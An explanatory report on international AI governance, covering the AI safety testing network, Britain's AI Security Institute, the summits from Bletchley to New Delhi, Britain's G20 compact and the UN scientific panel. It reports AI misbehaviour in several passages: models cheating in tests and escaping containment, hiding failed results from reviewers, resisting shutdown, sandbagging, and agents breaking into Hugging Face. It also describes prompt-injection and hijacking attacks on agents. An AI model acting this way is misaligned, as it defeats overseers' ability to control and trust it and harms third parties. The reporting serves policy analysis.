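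The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents passed about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages. Pass rates had reached about 99% in the earlier exercise, where models only had to answer questions. An agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or by not managing to use its tools, so the failures were not necessarily harmful. The AI judges disagreed with human judges on 23% to 28% of the tasks and were usually more lenient.

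In the hacking tests, agents ran into software faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

Results like these help testers more than they constrain developers. The models were already in public use, and the network did not disclose the names of the 2025 agents. The February report cautions against reading its results as a judgment on whether a model is safe or fit for release.

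### A new purpose for the American institute

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, as CyberScoop noted. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told it to develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

CAISI kept testing models and found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Combined with a trick for hijacking the agent, they let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

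The change is more visible in the network, where the United States led the 2024 pilot with Britain and Singapore and helped analyze the February 2025 results, but was the only member missing from the July exercise. The timing doesn't prove that the reorganization caused its absence. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, where they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

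The United States has nevertheless had considerable influence over the network's documents. In February 2026 the members published their first points of agreement on automated testing, which according to NIST reflected many of CAISI's efforts. NIST also said CAISI would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". The network's first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), coincided with a July meeting in Seoul and builds on a NIST publication.

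The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes the guide's advice to independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. Other members are working on questions the guide leaves open. Singapore has written about testing whole AI products instead of models alone, and Canada has written about which results evaluators should publish and which would help an attacker.

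The guide is not binding, and it doesn't cover which test results should stop a release. It could still acquire legal weight in Europe, because the AI Act requires state-of-the-art testing without defining it. The guide would be an obvious source for a definition, since the EU's own AI Office helped write it. If the AI Office chose to use it, Singapore or Canada would have some indirect influence over a binding rule.

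### What Britain's expertise has achieved

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is the best test of whether expertise gives a country influence, because it is a template for others. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the November 2026 budget put £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. It doesn't give the institute's share.

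The AI Security Institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and collaborates with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls this arrangement voluntary. By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). It reports finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but some safeguards have improved a great deal. For certain kinds of harmful request, the effort experts needed to jailbreak a model rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

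Developers have acted on some of these findings. The institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, policy enforcement and classifier training. Britain has therefore reached the highest level of influence, changing what developers do, without a binding law. But OpenAI decided which changes were enough, and no developer appears to have delayed or canceled a release because of the institute's findings.

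The tests are becoming less reliable. The AI Security Institute said in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported an incident in the institute's cyber tests, and the institute began building controls on when agents can reach the internet. A tester that can't keep a model inside a test, or can't tell whether the model solved a problem without cheating, is less useful to a government deciding whether the model is safe.

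In a November letter, the institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham had the letter published and called for an international agreement, which Britain hopes to reach through the G20. The institute's influence in this case came through its own government, which had a reason to put AI on other countries' agendas.

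### Kenya's contribution

Kenya is the poorest country in the network, and its part in the July 2025 exercise was much smaller than Britain's. Kenyan participants translated tasks into Swahili, judged how the agents handled them, and helped analyze records of the hacking tests. They also wrote ten new fraud tasks involving phishing and impersonation.

Seah and colleagues started with 158 tasks, 79 of them about fraud. Kenya supplied about one in eight of the fraud tasks. Most of the others came from existing public collections. France was the only other country to contribute tasks.

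Singapore ran the tests, so Kenya didn't need its own chips or a relationship with a developer. Unlike wealthier institutes, it had people who could recognize a plausible Kenyan scam and judge whether an answer in Swahili made sense. The 2024 pilot had found that Llama did substantially worse in Swahili than in English, but the American team had given it worked examples only in English.

Kenya's experience could encourage a small country worried that nobody tests AI in its language. Other governments listened to Kenya, and both 2025 exercises included Kiswahili. But there is no sign that any developer has changed a model as a result. The results didn't name the agents tested, so a Kenyan bank couldn't use them to tell which products to avoid.

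### Whether capable states can act as go-betweens

Some scholars expect technically capable countries to gain influence by acting as intermediaries between the United States and China. In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) makes this case for South Korea, Singapore and India, which she calls technological swing states.

She starts from the fact that nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers. Methods meant to explain a model mostly produce plausible accounts after the fact, and different methods can contradict each other. Governments therefore rely on procedures such as tests, audits and certificates. Drug regulators can similarly approve a medicine based on trials without knowing exactly how it works. Since the United States and China can't credibly check each other's claims about AI, a country that both trust could do the checking. If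 the two agreed to keep models that help with bioweapons off the market, for example, Beijing might let Singaporean testers examine a Chinese model but would never admit American testers.

Tran attributes a different strategy to each country. South Korea delays and hedges. After the United States restricted chipmaking equipment, South Korea obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their plants in China. Singapore cooperates with Washington, Beijing and Brussels on particular topics, and its voluntary AI governance framework has become a template for some companies. India changes how other governments define the problem. At the 2023 G20 summit, it moved the discussion from security toward development and inclusion.

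The network's record supports the part of the argument about procedures. In the 2024 pilot, a tester's choices could change a score by nearly ten points, so the countries that write the method have some power over the result. Singapore helped lead all three exercises and wrote the instructions for the human judges in 2025. It gained significant influence for a city-state through competence rather than computing power.

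But no country can act as a go-between for the United States and China within the network, because China isn't a member. Britain and the United States assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly, without a neutral third country. India isn't a member either, and its success at the G20 concerned what governments discussed, not the certification of models. South Korea's waivers concerned trade, and by mid-2025 Washington was threatening to revoke them. Only Singapore's case rests mainly on trusted procedures, and so far Singapore has used them among America's partners.

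Tran acknowledges that her three cases are a selective sample and doesn't claim to have proved that a country's position causes its influence. Her idea may still be useful in the American-Chinese dialogue, where Singapore could help define which incidents should trigger the planned warning channel, or test a suspect model for both sides. Neither government is known to have asked it to.

### Who decides what Britain may test

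Critics of relying on expertise argue that an institute's access depends on the goodwill of companies and the US government. Britain had trouble with both in September 2026.

Early that month Anthropic for the first time released a model, Claude Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to the British institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On September 22 Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models. The White House had asked both companies not to share them with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which cites Politico. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy.

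The administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed senior official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies". On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work.

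The June order against Anthropic's models had at least been a formal directive. This time, a request to two companies was enough to interrupt Britain's access, and no published rule set out when it would be restored.

Britain has some leverage because the companies and Washington both benefit from its work. OpenAI gets expert testers who find security holes before criminals do, and the United States has used British help to assess a Chinese model. These benefits are good reasons to keep sharing, and they may partly explain why the request lasted only a few weeks. They matter less when a release is urgent or the two governments are quarreling about something else.

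The AI Security Institute can also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But such tests usually happen after the weights are published, when they can no longer be recalled.

Dependence on developers may also affect what an institute learns. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that giving evaluators access doesn't by itself produce useful results. A company that chooses which version to share, and when, can leave testers with three days for work that needs three weeks. An institute that publishes harsh findings might also worry about not being invited back, though there is no public evidence that the British institute has softened a report.

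Parliament could require developers to submit their most capable models before selling them in Britain. Britain would then rely less on the companies' goodwill, as the EU does under the AI Act, but companies would care less about losing British customers than about losing the whole EU market. The requirement would not protect Britain from another American order like the one in June. In November Burnham asked developers to be transparent and offered them the institute's help in evaluating their models, which left the decision to them.

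## AI summits and Britain's plan for a G20 agreement

Britain can't make developers open their models to its testers, but it has more control over a meeting it hosts. A host chooses the guests and much of the agenda, and usually writes the first draft of the final text, none of which requires computing power. Britain, South Korea, France and India have each hosted an AI summit since 2023. Britain now wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to get an agreement on keeping AI under human control.

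### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Expectations were low. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that the summit would take first steps but not create a new regulatory framework. Few national leaders planned to come. Two days earlier, the G7 had published its own code of conduct and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI. According to the British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), some commentators saw the timing as a snub. The group thought the summit's one great success was its guest list, because Britain had insisted on inviting China despite reported objections from other governments and members of Parliament.

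Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU. They agreed that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The declaration is not binding. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers that governments would test models before and after release.

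Britain also used the summit to launch its own institute and commission an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It signed agreements with the United States on shared safety standards, which *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) counts among the summit's important results. All three still mattered after the declaration was no longer news, and Britain needed only one or a few partners for each.

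South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a statement that went further than the one at Bletchley. They gave examples of severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons or that evades human oversight, and promised to work out thresholds at which such risks would become unacceptable. They hoped to have proposals ready by the following summit. China attended but didn't sign the statement.

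Governments never set the planned thresholds. France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. It named the event the AI Action Summit and gave much of the program to jobs, energy use and AI in the public interest. More than 100 countries took part. The final statement praises the earlier summits' work on safety but adds almost nothing to it.

About sixty governments and organizations, including China, signed the summit declaration in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against paralyzing AI with regulation. Britain, by contrast, objected that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. France still benefited from hosting, since President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of AI investment in France.

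India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the largest. About 90 countries and organizations endorsed its declaration, which mostly concerns spreading AI's benefits and widening access. The United States signed this one, although Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What the text contains on catastrophic risk |
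|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | a warning of "catastrophic" harm |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU, without China | examples of severe risks, and a promise to define thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | about 60 signatories, including China, without the United States or Britain | praise for the earlier summits' work on safety |
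| New Delhi, 2026 | about 90, including the United States, China and Britain | support for voluntary measures by industry |

The United States and China have both signed two summit texts. Neither text imposed any duties, and while the first contained a warning, the second contained hardly any. China did not sign the Seoul text, the only one that came close to setting a rule.

### What companies promised in Seoul

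Companies made the most specific promises of the summit series. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including nine American developers, China's Zhipu, France's Mistral, two companies from the UAE and two from South Korea. Four more joined later. Each promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework explaining how it would test its models and which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below its own threshold.

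Each company sets its own threshold. Under the text, companies should seek input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that is the US government. Kenya and Indonesia, whose ministers signed the statement on thresholds at the same summit, have no comparable role.

Companies did better at keeping the promise to publish than one might expect of a voluntary pledge, though some were late and others did not publish. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks, including all the leading American developers. Mistral, IBM and the three Chinese signatories were not on its list. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and did not finish it until August 2025.

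There is less evidence about what companies do with these frameworks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was honoring its commitments. No developer is known to have abandoned a model because it crossed a threshold. Anthropic came closest in April 2026, when it kept Mythos from the public but still provided it to selected organizations.

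ControlAI, a British campaign group, points out that the commitments remained voluntary after Peter Kyle, a Labour minister, said the government would work to make them mandatory. The group wants Parliament to turn the AI Security Institute into a regulator with power to enforce safety standards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering a law.

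The EU's Code of Practice contains much the same commitments as the companies' earlier promises, and the EU's AI Office can ask signatories to show their work. A summit host can therefore shape rules indirectly, by getting companies to write down practices that a regulator with legal powers later demands. South Korea and Britain had no such powers over American developers.

### Diluted, or heard at last

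Many safety researchers think the summits have declined since Bletchley. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, praises Bletchley as unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the possibility that leading companies might build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Other forums, including the UN and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, were already dealing with AI's wider social effects. If so, Paris and New Delhi replaced the one meeting devoted to extreme risks with two more on subjects that other forums already covered. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Paris a missed opportunity.

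The other reading is that the Bletchley summit included too few countries. Twenty-eight attended, about a seventh of the UN's membership, and only three of them, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, were African. A government whose people mostly lack access to good AI in their own language would see future loss of control as a problem for other countries, whereas the New Delhi summit's agenda covered things it could use. It is also hard to call a rule on catastrophic risk legitimate if most of those who would suffer the catastrophe weren't invited to discuss it.

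At the New Delhi summit, several American and Indian developers promised to strengthen their evaluations in more languages and local settings, something a small country worried about testing in its language might have asked for. On the four levels of influence, this promise counts as a clause in a text. It is unknown whether any developer has changed a model because of it.

Safety was still discussed in New Delhi, but it had moved to sessions on the margins of the summit. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* reports on one such session, where a World Bank vice president appeared alongside safety advocates and the head of an Indian group that works on digital access. Few of the people there would have been invited to Bletchley. Nicolas Miailhe, whose organization AI Safety Connect ran the session, opened it by describing a race in which companies had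 committed billions and perhaps trillions of dollars.

Both readings depend on the idea that inviting more countries changed the subject, which the record only partly supports. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm and then the stronger ministers' statement in Seoul, so there is little sign that poorer countries resisted language on extreme risks. The two governments that refused to sign in Paris were among the richest, and both had safety institutes. Between Seoul and Paris, the host and the administration in Washington changed. France wanted investment and a different program, and the new administration opposed international rules of any kind. France and India titled their summits "Action" and "Impact". A host that wanted both subjects on the agenda could probably have included them, but it could not have made the United States agree to thresholds.

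### The Manchester Compact

Britain is interested in convening other countries largely because it has few other assets. It has no frontier AI developer under its own control, its industrial electricity costs about three times as much as America's, and its market is much smaller than the EU's. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most advanced AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that nations had a narrow window to "shape AI or get shaped by it".

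In September, on the eve of the UN General Assembly, Burnham told reporters that Britain could be an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and its institute's expertise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He said he had thought again after warnings from people who knew the technology, but didn't want to be a "doom-monger". *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports his view that governments, rather than technology companies, must make the biggest decisions about AI.

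Burnham went much further on November 30. The day before, the heads of the AI Security Institute had written to warn him that developers were using AI to build their next models, which brought closer the prospect of recursive self-improvement, where AI builds better AI without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives some of the evidence. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting their shares.

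The institute had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it checked transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning. It suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs, so its good behavior in tests is weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. The letter said that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it, but that this was "highly uncertain".

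Burnham presented this to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public know about the risks, because developers are open about them and quick to report incidents.
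- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first is the hardest because, according to the institute's letter, there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. Governments can agree that humans must stay in control without agreeing on what a developer should do when it can't show that humans are in control of its model. In Seoul, the companies promised not to build or release such a model. A compact that included the same promise, with governments instead of companies setting the threshold, would go beyond anything the summits have produced. Nothing Burnham has published so far includes such a promise.

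Incident reporting looks more achievable. The EU already requires it by law, and the United States and China are setting up a warning channel but have not yet defined what counts as a serious incident. A definition agreed in the G20 could serve both the EU law and the channel, and would give countries such as Brazil and Indonesia a basis for asking to be told about incidents too.

The fourth guardrail has little to do with catastrophic risk except for its mention of bad actors. But it addresses what most governments cared about at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and Britain will need support from some of them.

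Under the plan, the institute will also publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on December 14 and 15, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. Britain is most likely to shape a rule by writing the first draft. The institute coordinates the international network that published a testing guide in July, so it has material to work from, and few other governments have staff who could write a competing draft in time. The offer of expertise is more limited. Britain can teach South African officials how to test a model, but access to unreleased models still depends on the developers, and in September the White House interrupted even Britain's access.

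Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting international agreement ahead of dedicated legislation, despite pressure from Parliament. Waiting to legislate avoids a quarrel with American companies while Britain seeks Washington's support. It also means Britain would be asking other governments to accept checks on developers that it hasn't made compulsory at home.

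### How other governments and companies have responded

The G20 includes the United States, China, the EU, the African Union and most of the large middle powers, so an agreement there would cover nearly every frontier developer. The G20 works by consensus and can't compel its members. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Singapore aren't members in their own right, so Britain would have to invite them. The chair has discretion over guests. President Trump, whose government holds the 2026 presidency, announced that he wouldn't invite South Africa, a full member, to the Miami summit.

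According to Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, a White House official said in September, before there was a compact, that the United States would press G20 members not to create new institutions for governing AI. The administration then hosted a two-day G20 meeting on AI in North Carolina, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang attended in person and Elon Musk by video. Stan notes that the objection is to procedure, since the administration was trying to prevent the creation of any body that could write rules rather than proposing rules it preferred. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, adds that the administration wanted the world to follow its lead while its own officials were divided.

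Trump was blunter, posting in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The same report puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's.

The administration's domestic policy is closer to Burnham's list than these remarks suggest. On December 3, three days after his speech, the White House published a timetable agreed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest. By the end of December, the companies are to have internal teams and outside auditors checking the safety of their models. They also have to announce controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By the end of January, an independent board committee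 at each company should review its compliance.

Outside auditing is a version of Burnham's third guardrail, so Britain could propose that the G20 endorse checks the largest American developers have already accepted. That may be the most likely way to get the United States to sign. But the companies would be choosing and paying their own auditors under terms settled in Washington, and a G20 text that copied those terms would spread an American rule, even if Britain had proposed it. Britain would have to bargain for more, such as a right for other governments to see the auditors' findings.

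China may be easier to bring into negotiations than to get to agree on a text. In September, Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi Jinping's position. Xi's 2023 initiative already calls for human control of AI, so Beijing could accept the first guardrail without changing its policy. But if China also asked for the initiative's language on monopolies and supply chains, the United States would almost certainly refuse. China does not appear to have answered Burnham publicly, and it has its own new organization in Shanghai to promote. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was written months before the compact.

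Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his speech and planned to speak to Altman. According to The Straits Times, Amodei has since outlined a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, which would suit the compact's purpose. However, TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI* reported that company heads had joined American officials in September in asking the G20 for light regulation.

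Among middle powers, Canada seems closest to the British view. Before the North Carolina meeting, it signaled that it would argue for balancing innovation against public trust and safety. Australia and Germany are also likely supporters, since Britain's AI Security Institute made agreements on testing and research with its Australian counterpart in May and with Germany in June. Britain can't count on more, because according to Brookings, middle powers that haven't built a framework of their own tend to join whatever Washington convenes. Japan, South Korea and the EU did so with the supply chain initiative Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories.

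### Whether Britain needs both powers

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to work together and that Britain should help them do it. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), which Chatham House published two months later, after the speech, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the support of the United States and China.

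There is a strong case that an agreement on self-improving AI needs both the United States and China, because nearly all the companies that might build it answer to one of those two governments. If Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan agreed among themselves that humans must be able to stop a self-improving system, the agreement would bind almost no one likely to build one. Either power could also block the text in a forum that works by consensus.

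A middle-power agreement could still be a step toward a wider one. If a dozen governments came to Manchester with the same definition of a serious incident, the United States and China would be negotiating over that draft instead of starting without one. According to the Greek site Enikos, Politico describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and compares it with the work of Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20. Brown brought the large economies together on financial regulation in 2009, and their London summit created the Financial Stability Board. In September 2026 the board's chair told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

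Brown could use a financial crash to press for agreement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (March 2026) concludes that the politics of AI make coordination nearly impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises states and companies to prepare for an AI crisis so that they can act together after one. Burnham can point to cyberattacks, including one in November that used AI tools and forced Britain's pensions and welfare ministry to take services offline. He said there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined. The attacks have alarmed Britain but haven't changed the American position on G20 institutions.

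The timetable is also a problem for Burnham. G20 leaders would sign the compact in November 2027, and he has conceded that the world can't wait that long. If Anthropic's figures keep rising as they did between February and August 2026, AI would by then be leading most of the research that the first guardrail is meant to keep under human control.

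## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to assess AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all governments. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules that bind developers or states. Each of the 193 member states has a seat and one vote in the Assembly, so no government can exclude another, as the United States could exclude South Africa, a full G20 member, from the G20 summit in Miami.

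### The 118 countries outside the other forums

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contains the best-known figure on who takes part in making AI rules. The body, a group of experts formed in 2023, chose seven initiatives from outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20, both from 2019;
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention;
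- a 2022 declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly rich democracies;
- a 2023 statement by G7 ministers;
- the Bletchley and Seoul summit declarations.

It then counted the countries that had endorsed each text or, for the convention, had joined the drafting group. Only the G7 members were party to all seven, and 118 countries were party to none.

| UN regional group | Countries in the group | Party to none of the seven |
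|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Africa | 54 | 48 |

The count leaves out regional agreements and three UN texts, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, so the 118 countries had not been excluded from every discussion. It is also a poor measure of power over AI, since China, despite its computing power, was party to only two of the seven initiatives, the G20 principles and the Bletchley Declaration. The number would probably be lower now, because about 90 countries and organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration in 2026.

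The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the Assembly created, has since used the figure more broadly, giving 118 as the number of countries "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". The count does not support a claim that broad.

### What resolution 79/325 allows

The advisory body recommended both a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on August 26, 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), asks the panel for one report a year synthesizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can tell governments that a safeguard doesn't work but can't tell them to ban a model. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on specific topics. The resolution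 does not give the panel the right to inspect models or demand information from companies.

The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies and civil society can discuss many subjects, including safe AI systems, human oversight, human rights and poorer countries' lack of computing capacity. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose each meeting's main topics and write a summary, which nobody has to vote on or sign.

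The Assembly gave the Dialogue less to do than the advisory body had wanted. The body had proposed two meetings a year, at which governments could voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had overwhelmed their agencies. The resolution provides for one meeting a year and doesn't mention incidents.

The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. The panel can study how criminals use AI to hack hospitals, but probably not the US National Security Agency's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos against foreign adversaries.

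Governments stressed different parts of the deal. Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had kept its core demands, above all help with building AI capacity. Denmark, speaking for the EU, emphasized the panel's scientific independence.

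### The vote on the 40 members

The secretary-general, António Guterres, had to issue an open call and recommend 40 people for three-year terms, with a balance of regions and sexes. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Two are American, two are Chinese and eight are from African countries. Kenya is the only African member of the international network of safety institutes.

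The Assembly would normally have approved the list of panel members without a vote, but the United States demanded one in February 2026. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favor and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and a management role at a state-owned bank.

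In the G20, American opposition alone would have stopped a text. Here it changed nothing about who sits on the panel.

### What the panel reported about catastrophic risk

In its preliminary report, published on July 1, 2026, a few days before the first Dialogue, the panel warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that novices could use AI to do harm in areas such as biotechnology and hacking. The other is that people could lose control of highly autonomous systems, because there are no reliable methods for controlling them.

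The panel's evidence for the second danger includes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so they could hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose. In one set of experiments, attackers hid instructions in documents that coding agents had to read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

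The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late. Its own figures show how quickly evidence ages. It gave 45% as the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of knowledge and reasoning. In November, Anthropic announced a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, although the model could use tools and the two results may not be strictly comparable.

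The panel found that most governments, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It also found that a country that relies on foreign models and cloud services may get access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. The panel expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, as they did in June. It wrote that giving lagging countries better access to compute would weaken the "coercive power" of anyone who threatened to withdraw that access.

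### Evidence without access to models

The British institute can test a version of a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, if the developer provides one. The UN panel has to rely on what others have published:

- research papers and benchmark results;
- developers' own safety reports, and the disclosures that some laws require;
- public incident databases, such as those of the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology;
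- findings by safety institutes and independent evaluators;
- tests of open-weight models, which any researcher can run, although these lag behind the best closed ones.

These sources are good enough for some conclusions. If every known method of detecting deception has failed in published tests, the panel can report that no reliable method is known. The same sources are much weaker evidence about any one closed model. If a developer announces that its newest model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and the British institute has published its own tests, the panel can compare the claim with those tests. If only the developer has tested the model, the panel can do little more than point that out.

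The panel wrote that government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share, and that without independent testing, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It also described a promising method in which a second, smaller program uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can use this method on a closed model only if its developer gives them much deeper access than usual.

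### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The panel's first brief dealt with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), came out on September 21, as world leaders gathered in New York. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, it was capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevented it.

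An August investigation by the independent evaluator METR contains an example of each. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, which was not the task they had been given. They were good enough at hacking to break into another company's systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated were able to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

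The panel offered two explanations. The simpler one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, in which case better isolation and monitoring would help a great deal. The more worrying one is that the way companies now train agents can give them goals of their own, so that they deliberately break safety instructions and hide what they do. In that case, stronger isolation and monitoring would only delay the problem, since a more capable agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

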